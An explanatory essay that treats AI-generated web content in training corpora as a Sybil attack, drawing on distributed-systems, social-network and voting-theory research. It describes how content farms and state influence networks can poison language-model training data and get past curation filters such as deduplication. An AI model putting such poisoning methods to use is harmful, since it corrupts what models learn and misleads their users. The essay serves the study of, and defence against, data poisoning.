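# AI-generated text in training data, viewed as a Sybil attack

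## Sybil attacks, training corpora and the comparison between them

In a Sybil attack, one party cheats a system that counts its participants by presenting many identities, and so gains influence meant for many separate parties. The idea comes from computer security, where the participants are machines on a network. It may also apply to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of web text. Anyone with access to such a model can now fill hundreds of websites with its output. If developers collect those pages for training as though hundreds of people had written them, the publisher gains as much influence as hundreds of separate writers would have.

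Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe a publisher of this kind, which they named AutoBait. They work for DoubleVerify, which sells tools for detecting AI-written sites. They found more than 200 domains that each looked like an independent lifestyle blog but carried the same AI-generated articles and images. A page cost the operators less than $2.25, and a network like AutoBait can publish tens of thousands of pages a month. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026), many of the domains had once hosted legitimate sites whose owners let the registration lapse, and one had ties to a financial blogger who had died.

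A crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, stores each of these pages as a separate document with its own address. The record does not show that 200 domains have one owner. Nagornov and colleagues studied AutoBait as advertising fraud and did not look for its pages in web archives. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) did search an archive for pages from the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin news sites. It used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers build many training corpora. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 pages from the English-language site a year later. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15 million articles on 88 websites across the whole network by November 2026. French investigators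 have linked the network to a single company, TigerWeb. Pravda is a clear example of one party publishing under many names, but it is a poor example of generated text because it mostly copies from Russian state media and Telegram channels.

### Where the term comes from

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term for the forging of multiple identities in a peer-to-peer system, a network in which many computers share tasks without a central server. The paper distinguishes an entity, the real party, from an identity, the name under which that party appears. Peer-to-peer systems rely on redundancy for protection. For example, a user might store a file on five remote machines so that losing one does no harm. If a single machine answers under all five names, the user has only one copy but believes there are five. Douceur proved that such attacks are almost always possible without a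 central authority to certify identities. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the term, and Douceur cites Flora Rheta Schreiber's *Sybil* (1973), a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder.

Majority votes have the same weakness, since an attacker can create enough false identities to outnumber the honest voters, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out. Machine learning researchers had already been using the term "Sybil" for some years. In federated learning, many participants (clients) each train a copy of a model on their own data, and a server combines the results. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) compared an attack by one client holding corrupted data with the same attack by five Sybil clients, and *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) has one malicious client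 generate others to amplify its effect. These clients join a system and send it updates, whereas a web page does not join a system, and its publisher may not know that anyone trains on it. Applying the term to web text is therefore an inference from this literature and needs some care.

### How developers make a training corpus

A training corpus is the text on which developers train a language model. Curation means selecting, filtering, deduplicating and weighting its documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes curation in unusual detail.

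The raw material for a training corpus is a crawl of the web. Common Crawl has scanned the public web since 2008 and holds 194.9 billion page captures, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). A capture is one visit to one address, so a page can be captured several times. DFRLab found at least 17 captures from 2023 of a single article by the Russian broadcaster RT. Software then extracts the readable text and discards code, menus and other clutter. A page's design can keep its text out of the corpus by accident. The Chinese public-relations network Glassbridge built many pages that load their articles by script, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, and the copies that DFRLab checked did not contain the articles.

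The Olmo developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, the last from December 2024. A blocklist of addresses and simple rules on length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language removed 84.6% of them, leaving 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies cut this to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies, such as one article on several domains under different headers, cut it to 9.8 billion. A last pass removed repeated passages and left 9.7 billion. Such losses are normal. In *CuraWeb* (2026), removing exact copies alone reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

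Deduplication is the closest thing in this process to a Sybil defence, but it compares texts, not owners. It reduces an article copied across two hundred domains to something close to a single document, but mostly fails to remove two hundred paraphrases of it. Commercial publishers have their own reasons to paraphrase. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) describes an investigation by the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach, who found sites that used AI to reword real journalism to avoid accusations of duplicate content. Even near-verbatim copies can get through. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus* (2026) reports that hundreds of seemingly unrelated domains in the Slovak part of the FineWeb2 corpus carry the same machine-translated health articles in fluent Slovak. The audit lists the network as a candidate finding, and the claim that one operator runs it is a guess based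 on the shared content.

After deduplication, the Olmo developers sorted the web documents by topic and scored their quality with an automatic classifier. The classifier's examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, which could plausibly raise the scores of pages written in a chatbot's style. Finally, the developers trained many small models on different blends of sources and topics, predicted from the results which blend would work best, and sampled accordingly, including some good documents several times. The resulting corpus has 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76% of them from Common Crawl. Newer corpora extend further into the period when text can be generated cheaply; the web data in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) runs to October 2025.

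A crawled page may therefore not reach the training corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that site owners use to trap AI crawlers in a maze of machine-generated text. Two crawls had captured 36 such pages, but the study found only one among the more than 443 million documents that the FineWeb corpus took from those crawls.

### What training rewards

During training the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that step is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over the corpus. Write p for the distribution of text in the corpus and q for the model's distribution. The average loss then splits into two parts:

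average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the corpus, its inherent unpredictability, which no model can change. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution differs from the corpus's. It is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the corpus as it stands. No term in the formula depends on whether a document is true, who wrote it or how many people agree with it.

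Now suppose the corpus holds n human documents and m synthetic ones, all of equal length. The synthetic share is

α = m / (n + m)

A token drawn at random comes from a synthetic document with probability α and from a human one with probability 1 − α, so the distribution that minimises the loss is the mixture

(1 − α) · human + α · synthetic

With n = 1,000 human documents and m = 538 synthetic ones, α = 538/1,538, or 35%. Suppose a certain sentence is equally common in both groups. In human documents it ends with "safe" 60% of the time and "unsafe" 40% of the time, and in synthetic documents it always ends with "unsafe". The best-fitting model gives "safe" a probability of 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39 and "unsafe" 0.65 × 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.61, so the model makes "unsafe" more likely even though "safe" is more common in the human documents. If a different person wrote each human document and one operator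 published all the synthetic ones, that operator is one of 1,001 parties but supplies 35% of the documents, which is 350 times an equal share of about 0.1%.

Only documents left after curation count towards α. If filters removed half the synthetic documents and no human ones, the share in the example would fall from 35% to 21%; if they removed half of each, it would stay at 35%. Where documents differ in length, or developers repeat some of them, the share should be measured in tokens. The share also varies by subject. A model completing a sentence about an obscure topic draws on whatever the corpus holds about that topic, so a network whose pages are a negligible part of the corpus can still supply most of the text on one question. DFRLab's figures raise this concern because 40,000 pages, though very few among billions, could matter if they cluster on a few subjects of interest to Moscow.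 This analysis describes the minimum of the loss, which real models only approach because their size and training are limited.

### Voters, ballots and the registrar

The parts of an election line up with the parts of this process as follows.

| Election | Training corpus | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Author | An author may publish any number of documents |
| Identity | Domain or account | Nobody issues one per author |
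| Ballot | Document | Long or repeated documents weigh more |
| Registrar | Curator | Curators check texts far more than owners |
| Tally | Training loss | The result is a set of proportions, with no winner |

The loose fit in the first two rows matters most. A Sybil attack on an election breaks the rule of one vote per person, but the web never had such a rule. A prolific columnist has always had more weight in a corpus than someone who posted once, and nobody considers that an attack. The comparison holds only if those who use the corpus treat separate documents as separate evidence, for instance by assuming that a claim on 200 domains has more support than a claim on one. The training loss does something close to this by default.

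Curators sometimes act as registrars in the full sense. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers block domains under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network. They can block the whole network because investigators had already identified its domains. In the Olmo pipeline for web pages, the blocklist of addresses is the only part that relates to who is publishing.

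It is also unclear who the voter is when a model writes the text. If 300 people each publish one page drafted by the same model, each person has only one identity, so no Sybil attack has taken place. Yet the pages may share phrasing, emphasis and mistakes because they share a source. Treating the model as the single party behind them stretches the definition, since the model does not intend to pose as many people. The definition does fit when one operator runs many sites.

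### Commercial pages, deliberate flooding and developers' own text

Most of the AI-written news sites that Manach found exist to earn advertising money. By July 2026 the count had reached 15,000 in French alone. Fewer than 300 publishers had launched more than three-quarters of them, an average of 37 or more sites each. Some of these publishers invent journalists, and some create LinkedIn profiles to make the journalists seem real. They present these false identities to readers, advertisers and Google's recommendation system, and if their pages also end up in a training corpus, that is a side effect.

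It can still be a large one. The loss gives a page written for advertising revenue the same weight as a page written to mislead a model, and the habits that help a site rank (many domains, reworded articles, plausible bylines) also make its pages look to a curator like the work of many people. Intent affects blame and how an operator will respond to a new filter, but it doesn't affect the calculation of α. Some commercial operators also try to influence models. Jordaan reports that media companies sell "generative engine optimisation", the placing of text so that chatbots will mention a client.

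An attack in the strict sense requires the aim of influencing the model. There is documentary evidence of something close to that aim in some operations. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions, with plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and sham think tanks that would shape how both people and chatbots understand politics. *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026) reports that Israel has paid for articles in the hope that chatbots will pick them up. But a chatbot may also search the live web before it answers, and an operator can target that search without trying to influence training. The difference affects the remedy, because a developer can quickly block a domain from search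 results, while removing its influence from a trained model may require retraining.

How often such efforts reach a model is uncertain. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, for text from Reliable Russian News, an outlet of the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the outlet's pages in 2023, but the model reproduced none of their text. This is only weak evidence that the text never reached the model, because a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) imagine an attacker who posts automated comments on other people's websites. They liken this attacker to a botmaster, one person who controls many false accounts, which is close to a Sybil attack, though they don't call it one. Using simulated comments,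 they estimated that the attacker's text would reach the final corpus through about 0.13% of crawled pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Olmo corpus.

Developers also generate training text themselves, for example by having a model write practice problems or rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. This differs from a Sybil attack because nobody has deceived the curator about where the text came from. The developers know how many documents they have added, can set α as they choose, and can remove the documents if the model gets worse. They can do none of this with synthetic pages that arrive unlabelled in a crawl. The distinction is weaker when the starting material comes from the web, because a developer's own synthetic documents can then contain claims that an outsider planted. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the cruder kinds of planted text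 but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

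## What distributed-systems research proves about fake identities

A curator who finds the same claim on 200 domains would want to know how many owners those domains have. Researchers in distributed systems, the study of how separate computers work together over a network, have dealt with a similar problem since 2002, when Douceur asked how a computer could tell whether two unfamiliar identities on a network belong to the same party.

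In Douceur's model, all entities share one communication channel, and anything one of them sends reaches all the others within a fixed time. Correct entities follow the rules and present one identity each. Faulty entities can do anything their resources allow, including presenting several identities. No central authority certifies anyone, and entities have no private lines between them, because a physical line would itself show that a separate entity was at the other end. This system is easier to defend than a real network, since messages always arrive and cryptography prevents anyone from stealing another's identity. Douceur chose these favorable conditions on purpose, because an attack that works under them will also work under worse ones.

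A computer in this model can accept an unknown identity after testing it directly, or because identities the computer has already accepted vouch for it. Douceur proved two lemmas about each method.

### Direct tests

Two entities can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one alone could not do, so every direct test measures resources. Let ρ be the ratio of an attacker's resources to those of the weakest machine the system must admit. The attacker can present ρ identities, rounded down to a whole number (Lemma 1). If the weakest machine has resources r and can pass the test, passing it g times takes at most g × r. The attacker has ρ × r, which is enough whenever g ≤ ρ. A server 50 times as powerful as the weakest laptop on the network can pose as 50 laptops. A harder test doesn't help, because it would shut out the laptop first.

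Douceur described tests that could hold an attacker to roughly that number. A computer can demand replies within a short time, or ask each identity to store a large block of random data and then request pieces of it. It can also set each identity a puzzle: given a random number y, find x and z such that

hash(x | y | z) ends in n zeros

where the bar means joining the numbers together. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length that nobody can predict without computing it, so solvers have to guess. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, while checking an answer takes a single computation. Engineers now call this proof of work. Bitcoin uses it without trying to count participants at all: a miner's chance of adding the next block depends on computing power, however many names the miner uses.

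Lemma 2 states that if a computer tests identities one after another, even a weak attacker can present any number of them. The attacker passes the test under one name, which frees its processor to pass again under the next. Storage tests resist this better because the computer can keep requesting pieces of the old data, but they fill most of every honest machine's disk for as long as the tests run.

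In practice, resource tests have done little against determined attackers. In the 2011 tutorial *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, Yu put the market price of solving 1,000 CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to tell people from programs) at a few dollars. Limiting each internet address to one account prevents people who share an address from each having an account, and does not stop an attacker who controls a block of addresses. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, researchers who still recommend resource tests hope to discourage attacks but do not expect to prevent them.

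### Vouching

Suppose a computer accepts any newcomer that q accepted identities vouch for. By Lemma 3, a group of attackers can then introduce an unlimited number of fakes if the group has at least q members, or if its combined resources equal those of q minimal machines plus one for each member. In a group of q, each member gets one identity accepted, and those identities vouch for the fakes. A smaller group must pass more than one direct test per member. Rounding down to whole identities wastes less than one minimal machine's resources per member, so the group still has enough for q identities. If q is 5, two attackers with the combined resources of seven minimal machines can introduce any number of fakes.

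Lemma 4 requires only one attacker, with no more resources than the weakest correct machine. Let |C| be the number of correct machines, and suppose they run their tests at different times. The attacker divides them into groups of q and presents a different identity to each group in turn. Each group vouches for the identity it tested, so the attacker ends up with |C|/q identities, rounded down, or 20 if there are 1,000 correct machines and q = 50.

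The damage depends on how many faults a system can absorb. Almost all protocols for reaching agreement among unreliable machines require at least two-thirds of them to be honest, as Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) note in *SybilGuard*. If a system tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities, and each attacker can present g identities, Douceur concluded that it tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty entities. For φ = 1/3 and g = 20 this gives one in 60. The formula is a little pessimistic, because the fakes also enlarge the total. Forty honest machines and one attacker with 20 identities make 60 identities, of which a third are fake, so the exact limit is one in 41. In general it is

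φ / (φ + g(1 − φ))

Douceur acknowledged that a system could avoid these results if all entities had nearly equal resources, if everyone tested every identity at the same moment, and if accepting an identity required more vouchers than there were faulty entities in the whole system. He thought none of these conditions was realistic at scale.

### The lemmas applied to web pages

The lemmas concern machines that answer challenges, so applying them to web pages is again inference.

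Until recently, writing served as a rough resource test. Ten sites full of different articles suggested several writers, or at least a publisher who could pay for that much writing. Nobody designed this test, and it was never strict, since a publisher could copy articles. But deduplication removes most copies, so a publisher who wanted more weight in a corpus had to pay for more prose. Language models remove most of that cost. At AutoBait's upper figure of $2.25 a page, 10,000 pages cost $22,500. If a person needed two hours for each page, they would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. When Lemma 1 is applied to writing, ρ is the ratio of what a publisher can produce to what the slowest honest author can, and anyone with a modest budget can now make it very large.

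Douceur's paper warns that systems which treat each internet address as a separate machine depend, often without their designers realising it, on the organisations that hand out addresses. "Apparently unrelated changes" can then remove the protection those organisations provide. Douceur's example was a privacy feature planned for a new version of the internet's addressing system. Cheap generated text was also an unrelated change. It undermined the assumption that different prose comes from different people, though it was not aimed at training corpora.

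Lemma 2 applies almost directly to web crawls, because crawlers visit pages one after another. A publisher can fill one site in March, abandon it, and fill another in April, and the archive keeps both. A developer who combines 104 crawls, as the Olmo team did, counts the two sites together. Rechecking whether a page is still online resembles a storage test, but keeping a page online costs very little.

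The natural counterpart of vouching is linking. Suppose a curator admitted any site that q admitted sites link to. By the reasoning of Lemma 3, an operator with q sites already in the corpus could get any number of new ones admitted by linking to them, and a network of 200 domains would satisfy almost any q that a small honest site could also meet. Under Lemma 4, the operator needs no sites in the corpus to begin with. If it can persuade 1,000 honest sites to add one link each, and q is 5, it can get 200 sites admitted, provided that the honest sites do not coordinate.

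Sybil attacks still matter to a training corpus, even though Douceur assumed that there was no central authority and a developer has full control over what goes into training. Yu notes that centralised services suffer from these attacks too, and gives Amazon's product recommendations as an example. To find out which accounts belong to the same person, the operator of a service has to tie accounts to people, usually by checking private details such as credit card numbers. A curator holding crawled pages has no such details and nobody to ask for them, though personhood credentials might one day supply some of the missing information.

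### Defences that use trust between people

SybilGuard relies on the trust of honest people, which an attacker cannot easily multiply. It treats each identity as a node in a network and links two nodes if their owners know each other and trust each other not to cheat. An attacker can create any number of fake nodes and link them to one another. Links between fakes and honest users, called attack edges, are harder to create because each one requires winning a real person's trust. Even a large group of fakes therefore has only a few links to the rest of the network.

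Searching the whole network for such a bottleneck would take too long, so SybilGuard uses routes. Each honest node keeps a fixed table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one, so two routes that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from there on. To check a stranger, a node compares its own route with the stranger's and accepts the stranger if the routes meet. In a network of a million honest users, with routes about 2,000 steps long, the routes of two honest nodes nearly always meet. A fake's route has to enter the honest region over an attack edge, and all routes that enter over the same edge merge, differing only in how many steps they have left. Because the nodes along the way register just one identity for each number of steps, one attack edge lets in at most about 2,000 fakes.

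With 500 attack edges, the fakes accepted by SybilGuard could still match a million honest users, and above roughly 15,000 attack edges it gives no bound at all. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues replaced the single long route with many short ones, which rarely cross an attack edge, and compared only the last link of each. In simulations with a million honest nodes, SybilLimit accepted about 10 fakes per attack edge, so an attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges to match the honest users. The number of fakes per edge grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. No method of this type can reduce it to zero, because a handful of extra nodes leaves the shape of the network looking normal.

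Both protocols run on the users' own machines. SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues describe in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, is for a company that can see its whole network. Staff check a few accounts by hand and give them all the trust there is. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends, so that

new trust of v = sum, over v's friends u, of (trust of u ÷ number of u's friends)

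If trust kept spreading indefinitely, an account's trust would depend only on how many friends it had, and fake accounts would get as much trust as real ones with the same number of friends. SybilRank therefore stops early, after a number of rounds proportional to log n for n accounts. By then trust has spread through the honest region, but little of it has leaked across the attack edges. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

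Cao and colleagues tried this on Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with 11 million users. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with only about 5% of the accounts that users had reported. The result is impressive, but human inspectors still have to check the list, because about one in ten of the lowest-ranked accounts did not warrant suspension.

### How the assumptions held up

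These methods require that attackers have few friends among honest users and that honest users form one well-connected region. Such a region is called fast mixing, which means that a random walk through it soon reaches a point that doesn't depend on where the walk began.

Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, analyzed four of the methods, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, and found that all four essentially rank nodes by how well connected they are to a trusted starting node. This amounts to finding the community around that node, so honest people in other communities look like fakes. To measure the effect, they took an artificial network of 512 honest nodes and rewired it step by step into two separate communities, keeping the number of links constant. Accuracy fell until the rankings were little better than random. Across eight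 real networks, stronger community structure went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.81). An attacker who knew the network could do more harm by linking fakes to nodes close to the trusted one. In a network of Facebook users, this led the methods to rank fakes above honest people.

The assumption about attackers fared worse. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied some 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, then China's largest social network. Only 20% were linked to any other fake (the paper's introduction implies a figure nearer 30%). The largest connected cluster contained 63,541 fakes, with about 135,000 links among themselves and 9.8 million to real users, or 73 attack edges for every internal link. Most of the internal links appeared to be accidental. The operators' software sent friend requests to popular users, some of whom were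 also fakes. Real people accepted about a quarter of the requests, often from profiles with attractive photographs.

In the 2013 survey *SoK*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues simulated a Renren-style attack on a Facebook network and measured how often each of five detection methods ranked a random honest user above a random fake. The methods scored between 0.34 and 0.49, all below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

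The findings from Tuenti and Renren can be partly reconciled. On Tuenti, Cao and colleagues found large clusters of fakes with few links to real users, the pattern SybilRank was built to catch. Renren's fakes mostly had few links to one another and many to real users, but simple checks on behaviour can catch fakes like these. On a test set of 2,000 accounts, Yang and colleagues identified about 99% of fakes from how often they sent friend requests, how often people accepted, and whether their friends knew one another. Alvisi and colleagues worked out how such checks could also help the graph methods. Suppose that real users accept 10% of a fake's requests, and the network flags any account whose requests succeed less than half the time. To avoid being flagged, a fake needs seven links to other fakes for every link to a real user, which forces the fakes into the sort of cluster that SybilRank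 can find.

Later systems combined both kinds of evidence. Fakes can win plenty of real friends through simple social engineering, so *Íntegro* (2017) adds a prediction of which users are likely to be deceived. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it reached up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a method that relies on people responding differently to friend requests from fakes. On Facebook data, it worked on new accounts after only a few requests. A web page sends no friend requests, so a curator would need other signs of behaviour, such as registration dates or shared advertising accounts.

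### TrustRank and link farms

The web also has a trust graph, since a link is a mild recommendation. PageRank, the algorithm Google built its search engine on, models a reader who clicks on links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the reader spends there. Spammers responded with link farms, sets of pages that exist to link to a target.

The random jumps are what make a farm pay. Suppose the reader jumps 15% of the time, and call the score that any page gets from jumps alone one unit. If 1,000 farm pages link only to the target, the target's score is

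1 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 851 units

although nobody outside the farm has linked to any of its pages. This is a Sybil attack in all but name, with pages in place of identities.

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed TrustRank in 2004, two years before SybilGuard, on much the same principle. Good pages seldom link to spam, so trust that starts from good pages should mostly stay among them. People review a small set of seed sites, and whenever the imaginary reader jumps instead of following a link, they land on one of these sites. A link farm that no trusted page links to therefore scores zero, however many pages it has.

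Link farms can still profit from TrustRank, but only if trust flows in from outside. A farm that receives trust F can pass it around internally, losing 15% at each step, for a total of at most F ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7 times F. Adding pages doesn't raise this limit and only spreads the same trust more thinly, so the operator concentrates on getting links from well-placed sites. Cao and colleagues point out that fakes close to a seed receive a lot of trust because the reader keeps returning to the seeds. Alvisi and colleagues add that TrustRank, unlike SybilRank, does not divide a node's score by its number of links, so a heavily linked fake can outrank an honest but less popular node.

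Links from honest sites are also easier to get than friends. An operator can buy them or leave them in comment sections. Taking over a lapsed domain may be the best value, because other sites often keep linking to it, and the operator gets all those links as attack edges for one registration fee. Many AutoBait domains had lapsed before, although it is not known whether the operators chose them for their links. Comments also enter the crawl under the host site's name, so a score for the host is weak evidence of who wrote them.

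A curator who ranked sites by trust would also repeat the mistake that Viswanath and colleagues found in social networks. A village history society or a new blog in Slovak may have no links from the well-known part of the web, in which case the ranking would not separate it from a farm. SybilRank addressed this problem by placing seeds in every major community, which took about 100 manual checks at Tuenti. The web has far more communities, and many of them use languages that the curator's staff cannot read. Even with a perfect list of trusted sites, the curator would still have to cap how much each domain contributes, because one accepted domain can publish 10,000 pages.

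Viswanath and colleagues suggested limiting the influence people gain from extra identities, a less ambitious aim than telling real identities from fake ones. People often have honest reasons for using several names, such as keeping colleagues apart from family. The researchers cite SumUp, an online voting system that limits how many votes can arrive through the links between a suspicious region and the rest of the network, so its operator does not have to decide who is fake. The equivalent for a corpus would be to keep doubtful sites but limit their combined weight. Whether that works depends on the voting rule used to count the documents.

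## What voting theory says about extra ballots

A curator who limits the weight of doubtful sites is in effect choosing a voting rule. Voting theorists have worked out which rules still function when some people can vote more than once. If casting extra votes takes no money or effort, a rule that treats all options alike can depend on little more than whether everyone agrees. Better rules exist if extra votes do take money or effort, or if there is a default option.

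### Rules that nobody can game with extra names

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by casting extra votes under other names. Majority rule fails this test because, if A leads B by three votes to two, one supporter of B can cast two more votes and make B win. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, combined false-name-proofness with two ordinary requirements, participation (nobody does better by not voting) and neutrality (the rule treats all options alike). A false-name-proof rule that satisfies participation is called anonymity-proof.

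With two options, such a rule can move A's chance of winning away from 50% only when the votes are unanimous. Suppose A already has at least one vote and someone adds another. The new vote can't raise A's chance, or A's existing supporter would gain by voting twice. It can't lower that chance, or an honest newcomer who prefers A would do better not to vote. A result of 100 votes to 1 must therefore give A the same chance as a result of 1 to 1, which neutrality fixes at 50%.

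Conitzer's theorem shows that, for any number of options, a neutral, anonymity-proof rule must ignore the votes with some fixed probability, which may be zero, and pick an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every vote ranks the same one of the two higher, that option wins, and if not, a fair coin decides between them. Adding options makes the rule even less responsive. Apart from any purely random picks, an option that every voter ranks first wins only if it is drawn, which happens two times in three with three options and one time in five with ten.

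Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, weakened false-name-proofness to require only that nobody gain by repeating their own ballot. They still found that no neutral rule without randomness can satisfy both this condition and participation if voters may rank the options in any order. Their proof also shows that a copy of an existing ballot never changes the outcome.

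In a corpus, this would mean deduplicating claims perfectly. A statement on one page would count as much as the same statement on a million pages, so "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is flat" would have equal weight. A curator who removed all the benefit of repetition would therefore discard honest agreement along with fake agreement.

### When extra votes cost something

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, dropped the assumption that extra votes are free. In their model, a win is worth 1 to each voter, the first vote costs nothing and every further vote costs c. Extra votes then don't pay as long as each one raises the chance of winning by no more than c. The most responsive rule of this kind uses the full allowance. If both options have at least one vote and A is ahead,

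chance that A wins = 1/2 + c × (A's votes − B's votes), up to a maximum of 1

A lead of 1/(2c) votes guarantees a win, as does a unanimous vote. The table shows A's chance of winning under several rules, with c = 0.15 for those that include a cost.

| Votes for A and B | Majority rule | Extra votes free | Extra votes cost 0.15 | Supporters share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 100% | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |
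| 5 and 2 | 100% | 50% | 95% | 66% |
| 200 and 100 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 60% |

As the number of voters grows, close results become rarer, and the chance that the costly-vote rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1, compared with one half for a coin toss. This holds for any c above zero, though a small c requires a very large electorate.

The rule has to set c to the lowest cost that any voter faces, divided by the value of winning. Suppose a win is worth $10,000 to a publisher. If an extra page costs $100 to write, c is 0.01 and a lead of 50 pages is decisive. At AutoBait's upper figure of $2.25 a page, c falls to 0.000225 and the necessary lead rises to more than 2,200 pages. Cheap text therefore makes a safe rule less responsive to honest opinion, even on topics that nobody is attacking.

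Extra votes do more damage when voters share their cost. With c = 0.15 and a tie at two votes each, two supporters of A can agree to cast one more vote each. This raises A's chance from 50% to 80%, so each pays 0.15 for a gain of 0.30. Companies in the same industry could share the cost of pages in the same way. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such deals, shown in the last column of the table. It responds only weakly to the votes, and more to proportions than to absolute leads. If c is 0.1 and between a third and two-thirds of a very large electorate prefer A, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time. For three options, the researchers found a best rule only for single voters acting alone, and for four or more they gave only limits and a method of computing solutions.

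### Supermajorities and the status quo

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, gave up neutrality by favoring the status quo, which wins in their model unless enough voters support a change. They wanted a rule that would stop fake voters from forcing a change that most honest voters reject (safety), but still let honest voters make a change that the fakes oppose (liveness).

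Let σ be the share of ballots that are fake. In the worst case for safety, every fake supports the change. If a share t of all ballots supports it, honest supporters make up at least t − σ of the total. Honest ballots make up 1 − σ, and a majority of them is more than half of that, so the rule must ensure that

t − σ > (1 − σ)/2, which means t > (1 + σ)/2

If 10% of ballots are fake, a change needs more than 55% of the vote to guarantee that most honest voters support it. Out of 100 ballots, 56 in favour must include at least 46 of the 90 honest ones. A lower threshold would not be safe, because 54 votes in favour could consist of 10 fake ballots and only 44 honest ones.

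If 35% of voters are fake, the threshold is 67.5%. A proposal with 68 votes out of 100 has at least 33 of the 65 honest voters behind it, so the rule is still safe. But the fakes can veto any change by voting together, because the 65 honest voters cannot reach 67.5% even if they are unanimous. Honest voters can overcome the fakes only if their share of the vote, 1 − σ, is greater than the threshold, (1 + σ)/2, which requires the fake share, σ, to be below one-third.

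This is consistent with Conitzer's theorem, because a rule that favours the status quo is not neutral. Someone with enough fake votes can still block a change, or push through one that a narrow honest majority supports.

The guarantee also depends on a good estimate of σ, which Shahaf and colleagues suggest getting by checking a random sample of voters. If the threshold is 55% but 20 of 100 voters are fake, a proposal can pass with 20 fake votes and 36 honest ones, even though 44 of the 80 honest voters oppose it.

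The calculation assumes that every honest voter takes part. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) considers what happens if some abstain while every fake votes. In one example, three honest voters prefer the status quo but only one of them votes, and two fakes carry the change by two votes to one. Adding two virtual votes for the status quo reverses the result. Adding virtual votes is equivalent to requiring a supermajority. With 100 ballots and ten virtual votes for the status quo, a change needs more than 55 votes to win. The paper proves that no rule offers a better trade-off between safety and liveness if any of the honest voters might abstain. Abstention is normal on the web, since most people publish nothing on most subjects, while a network of sites can cover all of them.

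### Why separate authors are not enough

Even a perfect list of voters would not make their votes independent. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns majority votes between two options, explains why independence matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it assumes that voters are competent and independent. Under those assumptions, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters, about 98% with 101, and almost always with enough voters.

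But voters who rely on the same evidence can all be wrong. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that perhaps every jury is in this position, because jurors see one body of evidence and not the crime itself. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors makes the wrong verdict more likely.

Statisticians have a formula for the loss. Take m estimates of the same quantity, each with variance v, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them (no longer Douceur's ratio of resources). The variance of their average is

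v × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

An average of independent estimates has a variance of v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally precise:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

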